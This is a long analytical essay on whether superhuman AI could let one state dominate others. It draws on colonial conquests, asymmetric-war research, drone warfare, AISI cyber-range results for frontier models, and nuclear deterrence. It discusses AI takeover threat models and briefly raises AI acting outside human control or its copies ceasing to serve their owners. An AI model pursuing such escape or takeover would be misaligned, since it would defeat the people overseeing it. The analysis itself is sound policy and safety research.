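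In *Myths of military revolution*, J. C. Sharman, a political scientist at Cambridge, makes a broader argument against the theory that gunpowder made Europe supreme. Kinkel (2019) describes the theory in a review of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*. Between 1450 and 1750, it holds, guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers to raise larger and better-trained armies, and then to build bureaucracies to manage them. Sharman points out that the overseas expeditions had none of this; Cortés, for example, had no mass army or bureaucracy. Sharman thinks the Europeans succeeded because they could win local support and, above all, because they deferred to strong Asian and African states instead of fighting them.

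Europeans did overthrow large empires in the Americas. StrategyPage's review of Sharman's book says that disease was more decisive there than military superiority, and New York Journal of Books' *Empires of the Weak* credits both alliances and disease. Kokotajlo replies that even if epidemics destroyed 90% of the Aztecs' strength, a force that beat an opponent ten thousand times its size would still have beaten one a thousand times its size, which is remarkable. But an army that has lost most of its commanders and half its families doesn't keep a fixed fraction of its strength, and it may stop functioning as an army. The timing supports Kokotajlo better than the arithmetic does, since Cortés entered Tenochtitlan and seized the emperor before smallpox arrived. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reports that reading more history did not change his overall opinion.

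Kokotajlo and Sharman agree more than they seem to, since both credit diplomacy with much of the Europeans' success. If they are right, Mexico is a poor example of a technology so powerful that resistance is useless, which is how *Superintelligence Strategy* uses it. It better illustrates Kokotajlo's own claim that a small group can end up in charge without such a technology if its opponents hate each other enough. The Portuguese case supports him less, because taking a port is a much smaller feat than taking over a civilisation.

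### Industrial weapons

Sharman's argument covers only the period before the Industrial Revolution. Kinkel notes that the explanation based on superior technology does hold for roughly 1800 to 1950, and two British campaigns show why.

In the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain fought China over the opium trade and the terms on which foreigners could do business there. Britain never had more than about twenty thousand men in the war, many of them Indian. The Chinese emperor nominally had several hundred thousand, but they were scattered across the empire and often had antiquated weapons. British warships destroyed coastal forts from a distance, and steamers towed them up rivers against wind and current. Fewer than a hundred British troops died in battle, though disease killed far more. Chinese deaths ran into the thousands. The war ended after the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand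 Canal crosses the Yangtze, and so cut the main grain route to Beijing.

The treaty that ended the First Opium War in 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong, five open ports and a large payment in silver. Britain did not try to take control of China. British and Chinese officials quarrelled over the treaty for years, and in 1856 Britain went to war again, this time alongside France, to get more. Naval superiority was enough to force China's government to sign a treaty, but making the government carry out the terms as Britain wanted took another war.

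The battle of Omdurman, near Khartoum, was even more one-sided. On 2 September 1898 a British-led army of about 25,000, most of them Egyptian and Sudanese, met about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which had ruled Sudan since the 1880s. The Mahdists charged across open ground in daylight against artillery, magazine rifles and Maxim machine guns. By noon about 10,000 Mahdists and about fifty soldiers of the British-led army were dead. The British commander, Kitchener, had spent two years reaching Omdurman and had built a railway across the desert to supply his army. The Mahdist state collapsed, and Britain controlled Sudan until the 1950s.

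The Mahdists had some choice about how to fight. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) reports that Mao Zedong took Omdurman as an example of what always happens when people with inferior weapons fight a modern army on that army's terms. Thirteen years before Omdurman, the Mahdists had captured Khartoum from a garrison under a British general after a siege of many months. In 1896, Ethiopia destroyed an invading Italian army at Adwa with far more men than the Italians and many modern rifles bought from Europeans. Ethiopia had no factories that could make such rifles, but it needed only a willing seller, and the diffusion lag was short enough for that war.

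### The American nuclear monopoly

Few states have ever had as large a lead over their main rival as the United States had over the Soviet Union after the Second World War. For four years, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It also produced about half of the world's industrial output, and its homeland was intact, while the Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people.

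The United States got surprisingly little from this lead. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections first and American disarmament afterwards, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. The Americans sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they saved the city by flying in food and coal for almost a year. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb, built with help from stolen American designs.

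One reason is that the arsenal was small. The United States had about ten bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and the aircraft carrying them would have had to get through Soviet air defences. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. Another reason is that the weapon suited few purposes. A threat to destroy Moscow over blocked roads to Berlin was not very believable, and American leaders did not want to kill millions of people who had been their allies three years before. A few Americans argued for attacking before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but the government never adopted the idea.

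The American nuclear monopoly may still have discouraged Stalin from going further in Berlin or invading western Europe, though nobody knows whether he wanted to. But deterring an attack is easier than making a government give up something it already holds.

### Why big nations lose small wars

Andrew Mack explains defeats like Vietnam by what each side has to lose. The stronger side can occupy the weaker side's homeland but can't be invaded in return. Mack argues that the war is therefore total for the people under occupation, who will put nearly everything else aside to win it. For the occupier the war is limited, so it competes with domestic concerns such as schools, taxes and the next election, and people at home are unsure why their sons should die in it.

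The rest of Mack's argument follows from this:

1. The occupier's armed forces are so much stronger that it expects a quick victory.
2. The insurgents avoid battles they would lose and survive.
3. The occupier sends more troops, because troops spread out to hold territory are easy to attack, while troops that concentrate leave other places unguarded.
4. The larger army means more deaths, higher taxes and perhaps conscription, which turn people at home against the war.
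5. The government leaves, though it still has the means to fight on.

Battlefield losses matter in this argument only if they cause political damage at home. Mack's figures for Indochina fit this well, because neither France nor the United States came close to running out of soldiers. France had ruled the region for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 men there and gave up after losing the battle of Dien Bien Phu, which involved only 3% of its forces in Indochina. The Americans later sent half a million, less than a quarter of one per cent of their population.

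Mack thought that dictatorships faced the same pressure as democracies, but from inside the ruling elite, and he cited Portugal, which was then fighting to keep its African colonies. In the spring of 1974, after he had finished the article, Portuguese officers tired of those wars overthrew the government. The Soviet Union, also not a democracy, left Afghanistan in 1989 after losing about 15,000 people in nearly ten years of war. Cassidy, an American army major who studied the Russian campaigns in Afghanistan and Chechnya, concludes that small wars are difficult for every great power.

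### Arreguín-Toft's wars

Ivan Arreguín-Toft accepts that public opinion drove the United States out of Vietnam but doubts that unequal stakes explain such outcomes in general. Strong states often convince themselves that a minor war is vital. Britain fought the Boers in South Africa partly because it thought the sea route to India, and with it the empire, depended on the Cape. Unequal stakes also cannot explain why some of these wars end in weeks while others drag on. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) argues that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact.

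He calls a strategy direct if it aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and indirect if it aims to destroy the will to fight. The attacker can use its army against the other army, which is direct, or use what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians, which is indirect. The defender can fight the attacking army directly or wage guerrilla war, which is indirect. If both sides choose the same type of strategy, the stronger side keeps its advantage and should win quickly. If they choose different types, the war drags on and the stronger side's public loses patience.

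To test this, he collected 197 wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the result for the stronger side because strong states have commitments elsewhere. A war qualified if the stronger side was still at least five times as powerful. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million and 256,000. After halving, the ratio was about 50 to 1, or 53 to 1 with allies included. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side.

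The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, and its share of victories rose over time. The win rates below are from his later book, as reported in Adrien Schu's review, *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (French Ministry of Defence, 2013). The last column is from the article, in which the strategies could be classified for fewer wars.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won | Opposite strategies |
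|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% | 12% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% | 35% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% | 51% | 22% |

Strategy seems to matter. The stronger side won about 77% of the wars in which the two sides' strategies matched, but only 36% of those in which they were opposite. Wars with opposite strategies also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7. Arreguín-Toft thinks weak states increasingly copied Mao's guerrilla methods after 1945, while strong states prepared for tank battles in Europe.

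But strategy explains much less of the trend than he suggests. The two sides used opposite strategies in only 22 of the 173 wars the book compares, and the weaker side won about 14 of those. It also won about 35 wars in which the strategies matched, where his theory puts it at a disadvantage. If the win rates for matching and opposite strategies had stayed constant, the growing share of opposite strategies would have raised the weaker side's success rate by about seven percentage points between the first period and the last, but it rose by 39. Schu uses the book's own figures to show that when the strategies matched, the weaker side won 7% of the time before 1850 and 32% after 1950, so something else must also have been helping it. Possible causes include nationalism and the spread of modern small arms.

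The two best-known cases fit the theory badly. Arreguín-Toft divides Vietnam into four overlapping contests, of which the United States won two, and says that it had defeated the North militarily by 1969. The article's text classes the war as a whole as one in which the two sides used opposite strategies, but its appendix classes it as one in which their strategies matched. Schu objects that if the communists lost the military contest but won by waiting, their will decided the war, which is close to Mack's earlier argument. In Afghanistan the Soviet army turned to barbarism against guerrillas, and the theory predicts that it should have won. Arreguín-Toft accepts that this case counts against his theory.

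His measure of power also leaves out technology. He counts Britain and France as the weak side in their war with China in 1856–1860 because China had many more people and soldiers. He also counts Japan as the weak side when it beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. All three results count as victories for the weak. A small country with superhuman AI would count as weak too, so these percentages are poor evidence of how often the side with inferior technology wins.

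### What superhuman AI would change

The conquerors of the Americas needed the people they conquered. A few hundred Spaniards could not have fed themselves, found their way, spoken to anyone or worked a silver mine without local help, and local people could withhold that help. A state with superhuman AI and capable robots might need nothing from a foreign population except its land and minerals, or its promise not to interfere. A strike or a boycott would then lose most of its power to put pressure on that state.

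The conquistadors also had ordinary human limits. Cortés could be in only one place at a time, and letters to Spain took months. Pizarro fell out with his partner Almagro, their followers fought a civil war, and Almagro's side murdered Pizarro in 1541. Many copies of a superintelligence could negotiate with every faction in every country at once, and might find an ally in each country, as Cortés did in Tlaxcala. If diplomacy mattered as much as Kokotajlo and Sharman think, this could be more useful than better weapons. But it assumes that the copies would keep working together and serving their owner, which nobody can guarantee.

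Other differences favour the defenders. The Aztecs and Incas knew nothing of Europe until Europeans arrived, so they had no time to study horses or hear what had happened to other people. Governments today watch each other's AI closely. A rival a few months behind is in a much better position than Atahualpa was, and is more like Ethiopia in 1896 if it can buy, copy or steal what it needs. The Spanish conquests become the better comparison only if the leader's systems improve so fast that a few months equal centuries of ordinary progress.

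AI could also weaken the mechanism that Mack describes. If machines did the fighting and paid for themselves, the occupier would have no soldiers killed or drafted, and its public might never want to end the war. Henry Kissinger's remark about Vietnam, that the guerrilla wins if he does not lose, holds only if the other side eventually wants to leave. AI might also let a weak country attack the occupier's homeland, for instance through its power grid. Such attacks would increase the harm the occupier suffers, but they could also unite its public behind the war, since people would no longer think of it as somebody else's.

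Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population willing to help them. In the Caucasus, the Russian army failed for decades to defeat Muslim fighters in the beech forests of Chechnya. Resistance collapsed in 1859, after the army cut the forests down and brought up heavy artillery. Machines that could watch every valley and recognise every face might achieve the same result without clearing any forest. Guerrillas also depend on the enemy's restraint, because they leave their families within its reach. Arreguín-Toft describes how the Boer commanders voted narrowly to keep fighting in 1900 because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. Brutality has often failed to produce lasting control. French brutality in Algeria failed partly because it outraged voters in France and drove more Algerians into resistance.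 A ruler who ignored public opinion and could find every rebel would have less to fear from either reaction.

The nuclear monopoly is least useful as a precedent for what AI could do besides destroy. A bomb can only destroy, so it was useless for governing Czechoslovakia or persuading Stalin. Superhuman AI could also spy, bargain, bribe and govern, and its owner could make threats small enough to be believed. The nuclear monopoly lasted four years, which was too short for the United States to build a large arsenal but might be very long for a technology that improves itself. However, American companies' lead over their Chinese rivals in AI has been closer to months. American restraint also had as much to do with the people in charge as with the weapon, and different people might have used it differently.

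### Choosing the cases

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his examples to suit the argument. He says he wrote down Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar story from the same period, and then found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of. This is better than pure cherry-picking, but he was looking for a success. Someone looking for failures could have found Aden, the Chinese coast, or the Mapuche of southern Chile, whom Spain never subdued.

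Arreguín-Toft's list is more systematic but has its own bias, because it includes only wars. Weak states that expect to lose often give in without fighting, so the list leaves out most of the cases in which the stronger state got its way without a war. The 30% win rate covers only weak states that fought, many of which presumably had some reason to think they could win, so it doesn't generalize to every weak state that faces a stronger one.

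Whether the stronger side won also depends on when the outcome is judged. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2005) contrasted the Soviet failure in Afghanistan with the American war there, which he thought the United States had won in a few months. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Sharman's argument works for 1750, looks wrong in 1900, when Europeans ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, and looks better again today, when those empires are gone. But later reversals don't help those who died in the original defeat, as Mexican independence in 1821 did not help those killed in the siege of Tenochtitlan three centuries earlier. A reversal might also never come if one side gained a decisive strategic advantage, since its holder is supposed to be able to keep it.

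## Would superior AI make conventional armed forces obsolete?

A state that wanted to command all the others would have to defeat their armed forces or convince them that it could. Below the nuclear level, AI might help through faster weapons research, better intelligence and planning, large numbers of autonomous machines, and cyber attack. Most of these need much more than AI, such as steel, explosives, fuel and time for testing. Cyber attack needs far less, and the evidence about AI is strongest there.

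Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee what AGI might do to national security. His list comes from a RAND paper that he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd:

1. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage.
2. It might change what makes armed forces effective, for instance by favouring finders over hiders or mass over precision, and so shift the balance of power.
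3. It might help people without expertise to develop dangerous weapons.
4. It might become an independent actor in world affairs, outside human control.
5. The race to build it might cause instability, because governments could misjudge how close their rivals were.

Of the items on this list, only a wonder weapon could make existing forces obsolete overnight. A change in what makes forces effective could do so over years, but it would favour the states that adapted best, which might not be the states with the best AI. Help for non-experts would tend to spread power rather than concentrate it.

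### From a design to a weapon

A superintelligence might need only a week to design a missile that would take human engineers ten years. Its owner would still have to find the materials, build a production line, test the missile and produce it in useful numbers. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make a similar argument about AI and the economy, that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

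The Manhattan Project gives a rough idea of how a new weapon's cost divides between design and production. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the atomic bomb, took about 4% of the project's money, while more than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. Free design work would therefore have saved little directly. But the Americans built several kinds of uranium plant because nobody knew which would work best, so better knowledge might have saved a lot.

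AI might also reduce the need to test weapons, because better simulations could let engineers skip more tests. The designers of the first atomic bombs trusted the simpler of their two designs enough that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test, but they tested the more complicated one in New Mexico first. Simulations would help least with predicting the enemy's response, which engineers can't measure in a laboratory.

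### Who can use a new weapon

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who gains from a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change its recruitment, training and sense of purpose to adopt it. The cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian buyers help pay for the underlying technology. Horowitz expects armed forces to change more easily if they define their job broadly, spend money on experiments and have had little time to build up internal opposition to reform.

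If an innovation mainly costs money, rich states adopt it and usually keep their position. If it mainly requires reorganisation, wealth helps less, and a leading power can fall behind a poorer one that adapts. Britain, for example, had the first aircraft carriers but used their planes mostly to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as their main striking force and were well ahead by 1941. An innovation that requires little money and little reorganisation spreads quickly, so nobody gains much by being first.

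AI is expensive to develop but cheap to copy and run, and commercial customers pay for much of it. On Horowitz's theory, this should help it spread. The organisational obstacles could be much greater than the financial ones. An air force run by pilots may not want to replace pilots, and a general who is legally responsible for an attack may refuse to let a machine choose the target. AI could write the new doctrine and train the staff, but it could not make the air force accept the changes. Mitre uses Horowitz's book to apply to armed forces what Ding argues about economies, that adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it. But Horowitz's cases, like Ding's, are innovations that humans had to learn to use. A force made up mostly of machines would have fewer human habits to change, and a government that feared imminent defeat might overrule its generals.

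### Planning and the use of forces

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) is the best-known case against judging armies by their equipment. Biddle argues that since about 1918, firepower has been so deadly that armies survive only by using what he calls the modern system. In this system, attackers spread out, use cover, move in small groups and suppress the defenders with supporting fire. Defenders also spread out and hide, and they arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve to block a breakthrough.

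Two of his cases show how much this can matter. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines in France with hardly any tanks and only slightly more troops than the Allies on the Western Front as a whole. The British had put too many men too far forward. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British attacked in Normandy with more than a thousand tanks and an enormous air bombardment. The German defence was deep and well hidden, and the British lost several hundred tanks to gain about seven miles.

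Biddle's findings can support arguments both for and against AI's military importance. If skill matters more than equipment, an army with ordinary equipment and a superhuman commander could fight very well. AI might also advise every platoon, the level at which the modern system is hardest to carry out. But Goodwood suggests a limit to what an attacker can gain against a competent defender. The political scientist Alex Weisiger likewise writes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense", and that even the best route through one would still bring heavy losses.

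In the 1991 Gulf War, a competent force fought an incompetent one, and fewer than one in 3,000 of the American-led coalition's soldiers died. Biddle attributes this to the combination of advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes, such as putting tanks behind piles of sand that revealed their positions and couldn't stop a shell. Weisiger similarly expects AGI to widen the gap between advanced and backward armies, but to give a smaller advantage over an advanced army that lacks AGI.

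Weisiger also doubts that an AGI could reliably outwit an enemy through better planning. If a defender can guard only one of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfect planner who does not know the result will pick the guarded road half the time. Germany took a similar gamble when it invaded France in 1940, since the French and British could have cut off the attacking army if they had realised sooner where it was going. Weisiger argues that an AGI might find the plan with the best odds, but that the plan could still fail.

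This argument works only if the planner can't find out what the enemy has chosen. An AI that could read the defender's messages or watch the troops move would not have to guess. Even then, the attacker would need enough force to use the information. In May 1941 the British commander on Crete knew from decrypted German messages that paratroopers were coming and roughly where they would land, but he still lost the island in less than two weeks.

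### Drones in large numbers

In Ukraine, a drone costing a few hundred dollars can destroy a tank worth millions. In early 2025 the British researchers Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also estimated that 60 to 80% of the Ukrainian drones that pilots steer through an onboard camera failed to reach their targets.

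Both sides soon found defences against drones. Weisiger mentions simple nets and jammers, which cut the radio link between drone and pilot. Attackers then began steering some drones through long optical fibres, which cannot be jammed. Drones made it very dangerous to move near the front, which mostly helped the defender. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2024, despite having more soldiers and more ammunition.

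Most of these drones need a trained pilot and a link to that pilot. Capable AI on board would remove the need for both, so a country could use as many drones as it could make. If only 20 to 40% of drones now hit their targets, perfect guidance would also produce 2.5 to 5 times as many hits from the same number of drones. Beyond that, more hits would require more motors, batteries and explosives. China makes most of the world's small drones and many of their parts, so an American lead in software might not become a lead in the number of drones that reach the front.

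Weisiger thinks resupply would limit an army equipped with AGI, because any weapon that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other side's main target. He also expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. Robots that could replace infantry as well as pilots would matter more, since they could occupy ground. A country with such robots would no longer need human soldiers, but it would still need an army.

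### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, represents a weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

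AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better a month later and also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could do with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen other tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

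AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive research and has three separate networks with stronger security. AISI did not plant a route through them. The model starts with network access but no login details and must gain administrative control of the research computers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it.

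| Month in 2026 | Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
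| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which adds that an unrelated fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

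AISI made the test easier than a real attack in several ways. It switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and no security team monitored the network or responded to intrusions. Some Windows protections were also off because they did not work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services that they should have had to work towards. But many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he does not take the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

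The leader also would not keep this capability to itself for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, but AISI cautions that open models may not reproduce the latest jumps as quickly.

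### From a company to a country

A company network is a very small part of a state. To disable a country's armed forces, an attacker would have to break into many different networks, avoid alerting the people who run them, and make the damage last until its own troops could take advantage of it.

In autumn 2026 several governments reported AI-assisted attacks. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), the European Commission temporarily shut down several applications after an attack first detected on 22 October, and had restored most of them by 19 November. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that an attack on Britain's welfare department disrupted online services, but pensions and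 benefits were still paid. The NCSC said that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper.

Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) identifies the tool reportedly used against the Commission as ARTEX, a free program that uses language models to run attacks largely by itself. Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and North Korea use it too. The Canadian and British governments have not named their attackers, who may not have been trying to cause as much damage as possible, so these cases are limited evidence of what a state would do in a war.

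Russia has had strong reasons to use cyber attacks against Ukraine. On the day of the invasion in February 2022, it disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian armed forces relied on. In December 2023, hackers cut off service for several days at Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. Ukraine kept fighting after both attacks, and Russia has mostly used missiles and drones to black out Ukrainian cities. Weisiger observes that no cyber attack has yet disabled a whole society in the way people once feared.

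He also points out that defenders can disconnect critical systems from outside networks, and says an AGI would have no reliable way around this. The malicious program Stuxnet did reach a disconnected Iranian plant, probably on USB sticks, and damaged about a thousand centrifuges around 2009. But it took years to prepare, and Iran replaced the machines.

NATO practises this kind of defence every year. In its 2026 exercise, some 1,800 people spent seven days defending networks that included virtual copies of their own countries' energy grids. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes a map showing many countries' grids down. One of the two Irish teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering, and the other never lost it. The exercise shows that trained people can recover from human attackers, but it is little evidence of how they would fare against a superhuman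 one, because AI was peripheral to it.

All this evidence from past wars also comes from a time when skilled hackers were scarce. Ten thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $1.7 million, roughly the price of one cruise missile. A state could attack nearly every organisation in an enemy country at once, and defenders who can repair one ministry in three days might be unable to repair them all.

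### Attack and defence as both sides invest

Defenders can use the same AI. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test version of its own research platform for weaknesses. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that as both sides in a conflict invest more, the added investment may favour attack at first and defence later. When armies are too small to guard a whole frontier, for example, larger armies on both sides help the attacker get through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the frontier, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

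A simple calculation shows how this could work with software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability *p* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that it has found and the defender has missed. On average there are

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

of these. If *N* is 100 and *p* is 5%, the attacker has about five usable flaws. When both sides improve to 50%, it has 25. At 95% it is back to about five, and at 99% it has one.

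The defender's later advantage depends on the two sides being about equally good at finding flaws. If the attacker finds 95% of them and the defender only 50%, the attacker can choose from about 47 of every 100. A state with much better AI than its rivals could therefore be safe from them while they remained open to attack. The calculation also assumes that repairs are immediate and that programmers add no new flaws. Haigh tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but a power station may have to wait months to shut down a machine and update it.

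### Testing the claim about wonder weapons

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding weaknesses that it enables a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the victim unable to retaliate by cyber means. He asks what the US government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the world's best programmers. The cyber example is well chosen because software is the only weapon an owner could make in secret and copy without a factory.

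To succeed completely, the strike would have to reach every team that could hit back and every copy of the victim's cyber weapons, which could be kept on disconnected laptops, some of them abroad. If the strike had an independent 99% chance of success against each target, it would have about a 60% chance of hitting all of 50 targets and a 13% chance of hitting all of 200. The AISI results do not come close to showing 99% reliability, because a model that succeeded only 80% of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs about 7% of the time. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real targets without risking discovery.

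The chances would not be independent if many targets shared the same flaw. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Nearly all were working again in about a week, but an attacker could have wiped the disks. A large surprise cyber attack could therefore do enormous harm. But even a completely successful strike of the kind Mitre describes would leave the victim with its tanks, missiles and soldiers, though perhaps with trouble communicating.

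Surprise weapons have mostly achieved less than their users hoped. When the German army first used chlorine gas on a large scale, at Ypres in April 1915, it opened a gap about four miles wide in the Allied line. But it had not brought enough reserves to exploit the gap, and Allied soldiers improvised masks within days. The atomic bomb is the best counterexample. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, though it was already losing badly and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it.

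The stronger case that AI could make existing armies obsolete relies on factories. If the leading state's factories and robots doubled every year for five years, it could make 32 times as many weapons as before, all better designed. An unchanged army would be in much the same position as the Mahdists at Omdurman. However, rivals would have years to see this coming and could build up their own forces, seek allies or attack first. Some also have nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even massive economic and conventional advantages would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed equal.

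## Could superhuman AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities even while losing a war to it. This makes nuclear deterrence the main obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage, because no state can get its way against all opposition if some opponents can do it unbearable harm. Some writers think superhuman AI would remove the obstacle by finding a rival's weapons, shooting them down or stopping anyone from launching them. James Fearon and several other specialists think this is unlikely, mainly because the attacker would have to get nearly everything right on the first attempt.

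### How a weak state can resist a strong one

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Fearon, following the economist Thomas Schelling, explains why it matters in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. For most of history, a state had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's people. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, and Fearon thinks this changed politics more than the size of the explosions did.

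North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons, it would need a great power's protection to survive a determined American invasion. Fearon thinks its arsenal now makes it quite safe from one, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. (The example isn't perfectly clean, because North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with ordinary missiles.)

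Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and often will, because it has more at stake. For example, Kim Jong Un presumably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him.

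In March 2026 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published an interview with Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, who largely agree with Fearon. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on issues that Russia cares about enough.

This protection is narrow. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a leader in AI might dominate most of the rest unless a nuclear power would risk its own cities to defend them. Nuclear threats are also useless against some dangers. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991, but it faced no invasion for them to deter. A state with superhuman AI might similarly get its way through trade and political influence, without making a demand that a rival would risk nuclear war to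 refuse. Winter-Levy thinks such methods are possible, but notes that sanctions, propaganda and cyber attacks have a poor record of forcing nuclear-armed states to give up things they care about.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is enormous, and because seawater blocks radar, navies search mostly by sound, but modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew knew the other was there.

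AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from many instruments. Sonar might pick up a sound, a magnetic detector the disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar a slight wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that such tracking is physically possible but has been too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable by doing most of the engineering. Pimpale expects large constellations of satellites with radar and lasers, and thinks some lasers could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather.

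The other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. It could keep its submarines close to home, as Russia and China generally do, and use its own sensors to protect them. Fearon repeats a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no enemy navy could follow them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

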